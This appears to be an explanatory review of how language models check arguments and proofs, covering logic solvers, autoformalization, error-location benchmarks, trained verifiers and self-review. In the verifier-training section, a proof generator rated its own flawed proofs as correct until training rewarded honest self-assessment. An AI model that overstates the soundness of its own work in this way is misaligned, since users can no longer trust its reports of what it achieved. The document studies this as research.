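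A model checking its own conclusion is usually checking one it rates as plausible, since otherwise it would probably have given a different answer. Its accuracy on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions is therefore a better guide to how well it checks itself than its average accuracy across all four combinations of validity and plausibility. If the conclusion is false, the plausibility that led the model to give it can also lead the model to accept a faulty argument for it.

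This last step goes beyond the experiments, in which the believable conclusions were actually true. The work on activations gives it some support. Bertolazzi and colleagues built the plausibility direction from what the model itself labeled true, whether or not the label was correct, so the influence on the verdict came from the model's belief.

The opposite error is to reject a valid argument. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B rejected 39 per cent of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and with reasoning it still rejected 7 per cent. A user who discards every conclusion that fails such a check will lose some that are surprising but correct.

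### Does hiding the content solve the problem?

A checker that asks about validity before truth can still be affected by plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked only whether the arguments were valid, and Qwen2.5-32B had a content effect of 35 points when it answered directly. Asking about truth afterwards couldn't have changed those verdicts. Having the model reason before its verdict helped far more.

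Replacing the content words with letters removes the influence of plausibility, but the model still has to get the logic right. The argument about students becomes "All A are B, some B are C, so some A are C". When Lampinen and colleagues used invented words, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, tended to call every argument valid. In the tests by Poddar and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same verdict on the ordinary and invented-word versions of a syllogism only 81 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 99 per cent of the time, so the substitution could correct very few of its verdicts. A user can still easily compare the two versions to test whether a model's verdicts are coherent.

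Translating syllogisms into logical formulas didn't help a small model when it still had to judge them itself. Kartáč and colleagues compared several ways of using Qwen3 4B on 500 English syllogisms. The model was right 84.2 per cent of the time when it judged the original sentences and 79.2 per cent when it judged the formulas. When a solver judged the formulas instead, accuracy rose to 95.8 per cent, so the gain came from handing the inference to a program. The formulas kept words such as "computer" as labels, so this wasn't a pure test of replacing words with letters.

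The translation can introduce its own errors. In one case, the model turned "not composed of computers" into a new label, "noncomputer", which the solver couldn't connect with "computer" in the premises. Replacing words with letters can also break a good argument that depends on what the words mean. For example, "The notice came on 28 March, so it came before April" is sound if the notice did come that day, but replacing the dates gives "The notice came on X, so it came before Y", which is not valid.

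Hiding the content also can't reveal a false premise. In the contract dispute, it would remove the word "delivery", which is where the mistake lies.

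## Can a logic solver do the checking?

A solver works on formulas, so its verdict doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is believable. Kartáč and colleagues got much better verdicts on syllogisms from a solver than from a small model. But people write arguments in sentences, so a language model must first formalise them, which means translating them into a logical language that a program can process.

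### From sentence to verdict

In the invented contract dispute, let each date be a day of the year, so that 1 January is day 1. A model that reads the contract correctly could translate the argument like this, where ↔ means "if and only if":

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Notice is in time if it comes within 30 days of dispatch, and otherwise late | InTime ↔ (Notice − Dispatch ≤ 30) |
| The goods left the seller on 20 February | Dispatch = 51 |
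| The goods arrived on 1 March | Delivery = 60 |
| The buyer gave notice on 28 March | Notice = 87 |
| Conclusion to test: the notice was in time | InTime |

The solver first checks whether the premises and the conclusion can be true together. Here they cannot, because 87 − 51 is 36, so the conclusion contradicts the premises. If they could, the solver would then check whether the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. If that is impossible, the conclusion follows. If it is possible, the premises leave the question open.

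If the model writes "Delivery" instead of "Dispatch" in the first formula, the difference is 27 days and the solver proves that the notice was in time. This error is harder to see than a misreading in plain English, because the sentence next to the formula can still contain the word "dispatch". Someone who reads only the sentences will find true premises and a proof.

### Checking a finished argument

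Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a system that checks a chain of thought one step at a time, using the solver Z3. For each step:

1. The model translates the step into a formula. If it still can't do so after several attempts, the program marks the step as untranslatable.
2. The solver tests whether the formula contradicts what the program has accepted so far.
3. If it doesn't, the solver tests whether the formula follows. If so, the program accepts the step.
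4. If the formula neither follows nor contradicts anything, the model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense, and translates them too. The solver drops any that contradict the accepted statements, then tests whether the step now follows. If not, the program marks the step as ungrounded.
5. As an option, another call to a model judges the new premises. It checks whether the document supports those that came from the document, and whether those from common sense are acceptable.

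The argument is valid only if every step passes.

In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from the year of birth alone, because no formula yet connects birth years with ages. The model therefore adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The next step is a rule that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. The model finds a broader rule in the document, covering children under 21, and the conclusion follows.

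Feng and colleagues add that the solver would have found a contradiction if the step had wrongly said "at most 15", but their formulas would not produce one. The premise caps Charlie's age at 18 and sets no minimum, so an age of 10 satisfies both statements. The step would instead fail as ungrounded. Charlie's birth date rules out an age of 10 in 2023, but the solver uses only what the formulas state.

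Feng and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter (puzzles made of simple facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about tax law). The figures are percentages. The last column is calculated from the others and isn't in the paper.

| Questions | Arguments validated | Right answers, all arguments | Right answers, validated | Right answers, not validated |
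|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |

On ProofWriter, validation is a useful sign that the answer is right. On BioASQ it is hardly a sign, since the system validated 26 per cent of the arguments for right answers and 21 per cent of those for wrong ones. Failing the check means even less on the tax questions, where a user who kept only the validated answers out of 100 would keep about 13 right answers and throw away 67. Most failures were ungrounded steps. Searching for missing premises helped a great deal, because without it the system validated at most 3.3 per cent of the arguments on any of the three sets.

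When an argument failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model the formulas, the added premises and the errors, and asked it to revise its reasoning. The share of validated arguments rose to 60.1 per cent on ProofWriter, 33.4 on BioASQ and 25.2 on SARA, but accuracy barely changed, going from 75.8 to 74.1 per cent on ProofWriter, from 81.4 to 82.0 on BioASQ and from 80.0 to 81.4 on SARA.

In the contract dispute, the check would depend on the fifth step. If the model supplies "the contract allows 30 days from delivery" as the missing premise, the solver will accept it because it contradicts nothing. Only the judging model compares the premise with the contract. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee that the premises or the argument in its original words are correct.

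### Checking while the model is still writing

A mistake early in an argument can make later steps wrong too. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each step before the model writes the next one. For each step, the model has to state the premises, any background assumption and the new conclusion. GPT-4o mini translates these for the Z3 solver, which tests whether the conclusion follows.

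The step then gets a two-part score. The first part is 1 if the premises come from the question, any added common sense is acceptable and none of it is contradictory, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the premises contradict it or the translation fails, with partial credit if the solver can't determine whether the conclusion follows. If the weighted average of the two parts is below 0.8, or the running average for the whole argument is below 0.5, the model receives a short description of what went wrong and tries again from that point. After two failed retries at the same step, the program keeps the best-scoring version, so a finished argument can contain steps that failed the check.

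Hu and colleagues tried this with seven models on eight benchmarks. The share of questions with a right answer and every step verified rose for all seven models. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 21.5 to 46.6 per cent. Overall accuracy rose by 7.8 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and by 0.2 to 4.3 points for the others.

Some of the rise in verified steps comes from the method itself, because the same program triggers the retries and measures the result. Suppose a flawed step has a 20 per cent chance of passing the checker. If the model gets a second try and writes another flawed step, the chance that one of the two passes is 36 per cent. More steps then pass, though the reasoning is no better. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, GPT-4o mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46 to 16 per cent, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.9 to 54.6 per cent. On the tax questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's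 share of unverified steps instead rose from 55 to 68 per cent.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from the solver. On the tax questions, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 60.3 to 73.2 per cent with the full score, and to 71.0 per cent with only the first part, which relies largely on a model's judgement of the premises. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with the first part alone (64.0 per cent) than with both (63.6). The baseline was a single chain of thought, so the extra attempts may also explain part of the gain. Hu and colleagues didn't compare the method with voting that used the same number of model calls.

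### Translating the whole argument at once

*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) has a model turn a complete argument into one short Python program for Z3. The program lists the claims in the text, definitions of the terms and, optionally, unstated common knowledge that the argument relies on. Working from the whole text lets the model choose its terms consistently, but one badly written line can stop the program from running.

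On 200 ProofWriter problems, GPT-4o reached 95.5 per cent accuracy this way, without the common knowledge, compared with 43.5 per cent when it reasoned in words. Arguments in ordinary language were harder. Pei and colleagues tested the method on chains of thought written by language models and labelled by people as logically correct or incorrect, 120 from each of two question sets. On MuSiQue, where the answers are specific facts, the method raised GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising correct logic from 55.0 to 74.2 per cent, but on StrategyQA it lowered accuracy from 79.2 to 59.2 per cent.

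Much of that drop came from programs that didn't run, which Pei and colleagues counted as wrong. On StrategyQA, 71.7 per cent of the programs ran, and 82.6 per cent of those gave the correct verdict. The questions contain vague phrases such as "longer than every number discovered in Pi", which has no obvious correct formula. A user can see when a program fails to run and could fall back on the model's own judgement, but no error appears when a program runs and misstates the question.

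### How often the formula says something else

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested whether statements that models had translated for Lean, a proof checker used in mathematics, kept their original meaning. For one system, 87.2 per cent of translations compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed, but only 57.7 per cent passed a test of whether they meant the same as the original. According to human labels, translation errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between these figures, so more than a quarter of the statements that compiled were mistranslated. Sending Lean's error messages back to the model helped it most, but nearly half of the additional statements that compiled as a result failed the test of meaning.

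These errors seem to be getting rarer. The language model that graded translations in that study rejected 54 by two newer models. A review found that only four of the 54 were translation errors, so the grader had become less reliable than the models it was grading.

Judging a translation is difficult even for strong models, partly because the right formula can depend on context. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, removed the context and assumptions from 146 items, which made it impossible to tell whether some of the formulas were faithful. Astra, an OpenAI model, recognised only 28.2 per cent of the items that could not be judged.

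One way to test a translation is to reverse it. A model turns the formula back into English and then into a formula again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applied this test to rules from statutes. Rules that failed were about twice as likely as the others to have changed in meaning, but passing doesn't guarantee that a translation is correct. The formula with "Delivery" would probably pass, since a model would turn it into "within 30 days of delivery" and then back into the same formula. Comparing that English with the contract would reveal the mistake.

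### Testing a formula on concrete cases

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) describes a method called Semantic Self-Verification, which solves logic problems rather than checking existing arguments. It marks an answer as verified only if the formulas behind it pass tests on concrete cases, much as a pupil can check an equation written for a word problem by trying a few numbers.

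In one problem from a law school admission test, Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might wrongly translate this as "there is a type of machine that Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair". To test the formula, the model writes one case that the sentence allows, in which Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, and one that it forbids, in which both repair televisions. The solver then combines each case with the formula. The wrong formula permits the forbidden case because radios are a type of machine that the two don't both repair. With "for every type" in place of "there is a type", the solver rejects the forbidden case and accepts the allowed one. When a case fails, the program can use it to help correct the formula, or start again with a new translation.

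GPT-4 answered 71.3 per cent of the 230 law school questions correctly with this method, and the program marked 21.7 per cent of the answers, about 50, as verified. All of the verified answers were right. Three disagreed with the dataset, but the original tests confirmed that the dataset was wrong. On four other sets of logic problems, the program verified between 25 and 75 per cent of the answers, and these were also all correct once Raza and Milic-Frayling had fixed mislabelled questions. Fifty right answers out of 50 is a strong result, though a true error rate of up to about 6 per cent could still plausibly produce it.

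Five wrong answers from the older GPT-3.5 passed the test. In one, it had translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the concrete case, so the two agreed. In another, it treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and neither of its two cases involved someone who was one but not the other. Like voting, the method relies on mistakes not coinciding. That is more likely to hold here, because writing an example is a different and usually easier task than writing the general rule.

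The test could catch the mistranslated contract. If the model reads the clause and gives "notice 36 days after dispatch" as a case that must count as late, the formula with "Delivery" fails the test because it doesn't limit the time since dispatch. But in the program, the model writes its cases from a description it attached to each formula. If that description already says "delivery", the cases will repeat the misreading.

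### Mathematical proofs in Lean

The division of labour between translation and proof works much better in mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Nobody has to follow it to know it is correct, whereas a person or a model has to grade a proof in ordinary language.

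On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after several independent programs had checked it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that a bug in one checker is hopefully absent from the others, and that AI models had found a number of bugs in checkers during 2026. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used, and it comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof.

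The communities separately confirmed that the code proves the right statement. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers put that version in its own file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The premises also needed checking, because Lean allows a proof to assume extra axioms. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

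Without such a comparison, a correct Lean proof can leave the claim people care about unproved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, explains which tests such code needs. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard says that in about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily have assumed so.

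The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short, its terms have exact definitions, and experts could vet it without needing a proof. Arguments about a contract lack these advantages. The model has to invent terms such as "InTime" for each new argument, and no solver can confirm the premises, which are claims about a document and a set of dates. In the dispute over the late notice, the proof takes only one subtraction and one comparison, and the difficult part is making sure that the formula uses "Dispatch".

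## How subtle a mistake can a model find in a long argument?

Most arguments are written in ordinary language and never checked with Lean or any other solver, so someone has to read them line by line. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim in a long proof can be invisible because the steps that build on it can all be valid.

### Knowing that an argument is wrong and knowing where

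A checker can be right that an argument is flawed but wrong about where the flaw is. Suppose a ten-step argument goes wrong at step 4 and the checker flags step 2, which is sound. Its verdict is correct by luck, and anyone who acts on it will rewrite a good step and leave the mistake in place. Benchmarks therefore score the verdict and the location separately. To get the location right, the checker must identify the first wrong step, or report that there is no error.

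In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask models to find only the first error, because it is debatable whether later steps that follow correctly from that error (accumulation errors) should count as wrong. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask for the first error but also score every step, and they count these later steps as wrong.

Both benchmarks measure accuracy on sound and flawed arguments separately, so that a checker can't score well by always giving the same verdict. If *p* is the accuracy on sound arguments and *q* the accuracy on flawed ones, then

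balanced accuracy = (*p* + *q*)/2 and balanced F1 = 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*).

Balanced F1 is stricter than balanced accuracy because it falls sharply when a checker is poor at either accepting sound arguments or catching flawed ones. A checker that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent but a balanced F1 of 0. One that accepts 90 per cent of sound arguments and catches 30 per cent of flawed ones has a balanced accuracy of 60 per cent and a balanced F1 of 45 per cent.

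### Early models repaired errors better than they found them

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as arithmetic and sorting words alphabetically. In one chain, the model had four words to sort and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. It put the word back in the last step, so the final answer was right. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was.

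Models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five that Tyen and colleagues tested, gave the right location for 52.9 per cent of the chains. Its best result was 91 per cent on tracking shuffled objects, but it never got above 45 per cent on arithmetic or word sorting. When models reasoned about each step separately instead of judging the chain as a whole, they accepted far fewer of the chains that had no mistake.

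To test repair on its own, the experimenters told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was. The program went back to that step, sampled until it got a different one (up to eight tries), and let the model finish the chain. This corrected 43.9 per cent of wrong answers on the shuffled-objects task. Going back to a random step instead corrected 20.4 per cent, so a fresh attempt alone could explain nearly half of the corrections. On the other four tasks, going back to the known mistake corrected between 18 and 37 per cent of wrong answers. The phrase "can correct them" in the paper's title is generous, since most of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

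Some right answers also became wrong, because they too came from chains containing a mistake. On shuffled objects, this happened to three answers out of 45 (6.7 per cent). At these rates, going back to the mistake helps only a model that starts below about 87 per cent accuracy, even when it is given the location of every mistake.

A year later, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, released REVEAL, a benchmark that also records what is wrong with a step. Annotators labelled 3,360 steps from answers to general questions, marking whether each step was relevant and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They then checked the facts against Wikipedia paragraphs and the inferences against the preceding steps. In one example, an answer puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million,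 and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is false, but the inference is valid, so the two steps get different labels.

About 77 per cent of the answers contained a step that the Wikipedia paragraphs didn't fully support, while 18.5 per cent contained a faulty inference. Many of the unsupported steps were still true; Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 and found that 21 were correct. Although faulty inferences were less common, the models that checked the answers had more trouble judging logic than facts. PaLM 2 scored 85.9 out of 100 at judging whether a paragraph supported a step and 77.6 at judging whether a step followed from earlier ones. The prompted models were biased towards calling inferences correct.

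### From school problems to olympiad proofs

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad level, and experts marked the first error in each solution, if there was one. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found errors in 3.5 per cent of those to school problems from GSM8K and 51.8 per cent of those in the hardest set. On hard problems, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the argument for it is sound.

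In one problem, the task is to find an angle with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces this to 208°, but then states that cos *θ* always equals cos(180° − *θ*), when the two have opposite signs. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, found the error by trying 30° and comparing the values. Its balanced F1 on the whole benchmark was 71.5, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini. These results are from 2024, and the solutions came from open models that were not the strongest even then.

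Hard2Verify is harder because stronger models wrote the answers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 80 recent olympiad-level questions, most of which had no short final answer to check. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of these answers. They accepted a step only if it was correct and sufficiently justified. The table gives the balanced F1 of six checkers on each task.

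| Checker | Judging each step | Judging the whole answer | Locating the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

All six models were better at judging a whole answer than at locating its first error. Llama 3.3 70B had scored 58.0 on the same error-location task in ProcessBench, so a respectable score on easier material gave almost no indication of performance here. The weak checkers all failed by marking nearly every step as correct.

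How a model checks the proof also matters. GPT-5's score for locating the mistake rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when it labelled every step and a program picked the first one it had marked wrong. Gemini's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, though several weaker models got worse. Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's score for judging steps from 61.5 to 74.6, but taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential, so one careful reading works better than many quick ones.

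Newer models do well when they only have to judge whether a proof is correct. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on expert-graded olympiad proofs. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by about 27 points because the model rejected many correct proofs.

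The checkers in that experiment saw only the problem and the proof. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports on judges that also had a reference solution. With the reference, the best cheap open models did as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at passing or failing proofs, for a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. A reference evidently leaves the judge less to work out, so scores from tests that supply one are a poor guide for a user with a new question and no reference solution.

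Models still have difficulty finding small, deliberate errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to six American olympiad problems and planted flaws in them, such as imprecise notation or a lemma (an auxiliary result) used without justification. Each flaw was meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points out of seven. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions and were within one point of each other on 85 per cent. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The set is small, and the experts gave identical grades only 58 per cent of the time.

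### Which mistakes get through

Separate scores for arithmetic slips, false premises, omitted cases and unjustified claims would be useful. ProcessBench counts mistakes in calculation or logic, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications as errors, but its annotators didn't record the type of each error because Zheng and colleagues thought classifying them was intractable. Most of the evidence about particular types of error comes from examples.

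Outright errors seem the easiest to catch. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had models check olympiad proofs and sort the problems they found into critical errors and gaps in justification. A critical error might be a false sum, or the inference from *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* to *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 because 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. They report that the checker seldom missed critical errors but often flagged gaps that no mathematician would mind, though this is an impression from long use and they didn't count cases. However, a smaller model in the tests by Naik and colleagues accepted a proof that combined inequalities invalidly, after repeating the faulty reasoning in its own assessment.

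Omissions are harder to find than arithmetic slips, which appear on the page. To notice a missing case, a checker has to work out for itself what the full list of cases should be. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 dealt with one case and ignored another. The checker, an open model called Seed-OSS-36B, accepted it. It also accepted a proof in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere.

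Naik and colleagues found that when a proof had a gap in its justification, models often filled in the missing argument and then approved the proof. One of their prompts uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. False premises are another problem. Using planted errors, Li and colleagues found that models that can spot a contradiction in a question often fail to mention it unless the user asks.

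A single prompt doesn't bring out every error a model can find. Naik and colleagues had an AI agent write prompts for gpt-oss-120B until nearly every one of 140 flawed proofs had at least one prompt that led the model to the right error. Twelve prompts together found 137 of the errors, while the strictest found only 108. These prompts also rejected as many as 37 per cent of correct proofs, so a user who trusted every complaint would discard many sound arguments. The error count has a weakness, because another model wrote the descriptions of the 140 errors and people inspected only 15 of them.

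For actual use, the agent built a panel of twelve calls, five with one general prompt and seven with specialised ones. The program accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve approve it. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent. The panel has the model look for different things, unlike the vote over quick judgements.

### Training a model to check proofs

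Developers can also train a model to check steps, but its accuracy depends heavily on how the steps in its training data are labeled. One automatic method labels a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right final answer. On ProcessBench, a 7-billion-parameter checker trained this way scored 31.5, while one of the same size trained on human labels scored 56.5. Different base models may explain some of the gap. But the automatic labels are clearly flawed, because a model working on a hard problem often reaches the right answer even after a wrong step.

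Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a checker on whole proofs instead. Experts scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier, as they call the checker, read each proof, listed the problems it found and gave a score *s*′. If the expert's score was *s*, the verifier's reward was

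1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score gets full marks even if the problems it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's rating, so invented problems reduced the reward. The average rating of the listed problems rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, those ratings came from the second verifier, and the first had been trained to get high ratings from it.

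The next stage trained a generator, the model that writes the proofs. Before training, it tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. During training, it had to assess each proof after writing it, and its reward was 0.76 times the quality of the proof plus 0.24 times the quality of the assessment. The rewards below apply when the assessment is honest and the second verifier finds nothing wrong with its reasons.

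| The proof is | The generator rates it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

A generator that can't solve a problem therefore does better to admit it, and better still to find and fix the flaw in its argument before answering.

In the mode that used the most compute, the system wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to address the flaws found in the checks, stopping when one proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. According to expert graders, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all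 64 checks, and it usually identified real flaws in its attempts at the others.

It is unclear how much of this came from verification, because Shao and colleagues report no run that used the same amount of computation without checking. Proofs scored higher as the generator revised them up to seven times, but the researchers' own verifier assigned those scores. The scores would also have risen if revision had led the generator to write flaws that the verifier misses.

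### Verify, revise and verify again

Huang and Yang got a similar olympiad result without training anything. Their loop uses one existing model in every role:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves the solution.
3. In a new role as verifier, it goes through the solution step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in justification. It must not fix them.
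4. It may review the list and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution to answer the remaining complaints, and the program returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times and gives up on one that keeps showing serious problems.

The ban on fixing errors sensibly guards against the habit of filling gaps in a proof and then approving it. If the verifier finds only a gap, it assumes the step is true and continues. If it finds a critical error, it skips everything that depends on that step but still checks the parts that don't.

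Requiring a proof to pass all five readings catches more flaws than taking a majority vote. Suppose the verifier detects a certain flaw in 30 per cent of its readings, independently each time. A majority of five readings will report the flaw only 16 per cent of the time, but at least one will report it 83 per cent of the time. However, requiring every reading to pass also means that a single false objection can block a sound proof. If the verifier objects wrongly in 10 per cent of readings, a sound proof passes all five only 59 per cent of the time, and it would almost never pass 64 readings. Both systems therefore need a way to remove false objections. Step 4 does this here, and the second verifier does it in DeepSeekMath-V2.

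With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in every role, the loop solved five of the six IMO problems. MathArena, which has experts grade models on new competitions, had already tested the same models by having each write 32 solutions and choose its best, and they scored 31.6, 21.4 and 38.1 per cent respectively. MathArena later ran the published loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5 per cent, against 57.7 for Gemini alone. This later result is better evidence because outsiders ran the test and the problems came out after the code.

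Neither comparison isolates the effect of verification. The loop also gives the model a second round of thinking at step 2, many revisions, and as many fresh starts as the user will pay for. Huang and Yang didn't compare it with other methods at equal budget, and they observed clear improvements at step 2 alone, before any verification. The loop as a whole clearly works, but some of the gain may come from the extra thinking time.

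All three models failed on the sixth problem, which is about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's final attempt relies on the false claim that every tile lies entirely on one side of the uncovered squares. A tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another.

### Arguments without a standard of proof

An olympiad problem states all its premises, and mathematicians largely agree on what a complete proof must contain. Even so, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of their solutions because too few experts agreed on the first error. Annotators agree less in other fields. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, those who labelled the general-knowledge answers in REVEAL scored 0.49 on facts and 0.46 on logic, while annotators of the simple tasks in the study by Tyen and colleagues scored at least 0.98. The REVEAL annotators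 disagreed, for example, about how much background knowledge a reader may assume and what an unclear phrase referred to.

A verifier like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 learns from expert scores, so if lawyers can't agree on whether a step in a legal argument needs more support, a verifier trained on their labels will at best learn one group's habits. The verify-and-revise loop needs no labels, but its instructions rely on a shared idea of rigour that the model has presumably learned from reading a lot of mathematics. Neither system has been shown to work on contracts, diagnoses or policy arguments, where a premise can be false in ways that careful reading won't reveal.

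For such material, *When the Chain Breaks* describes a program that searches the web for evidence about factual claims and sends inferences to a solver. When the sources conflict or the search finds nothing, the program marks the claim as an error and lets the user decide. This catches more false claims, but the user also has to sort out true claims that were flagged because they are hard to look up.

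The evidence also lacks long arguments. The answers in Hard2Verify average about nine steps, and those in ProcessBench average between five and nine. A legal brief or research paper can have hundreds of steps, and a premise on page 2 may matter again on page 40.

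## Does a model improve its answer when asked to review it?

Many users who doubt an answer ask the model to check it in the same conversation, without pointing out an error. A review prompt like this takes little effort, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether it improves answers.

### The dispute of 2023

*Self-Refine* (2023) describes a loop in which a model writes an answer, writes feedback on it and revises the answer accordingly. The model repeats the last two steps until the answer meets a stopping condition. The same model does all three steps, with a separate prompt for each and no extra training. Across seven tasks, including writing dialogue and speeding up code, the loop improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, though it barely changed scores on school arithmetic. *Reflexion* (2023) describes another method and reports gains on questions that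 require combining several facts.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested review on reasoning problems, including CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The model answered, reviewed its answer for mistakes, then answered again using that feedback. They ran this twice with no outside signal, and once more with an answer key that stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

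| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

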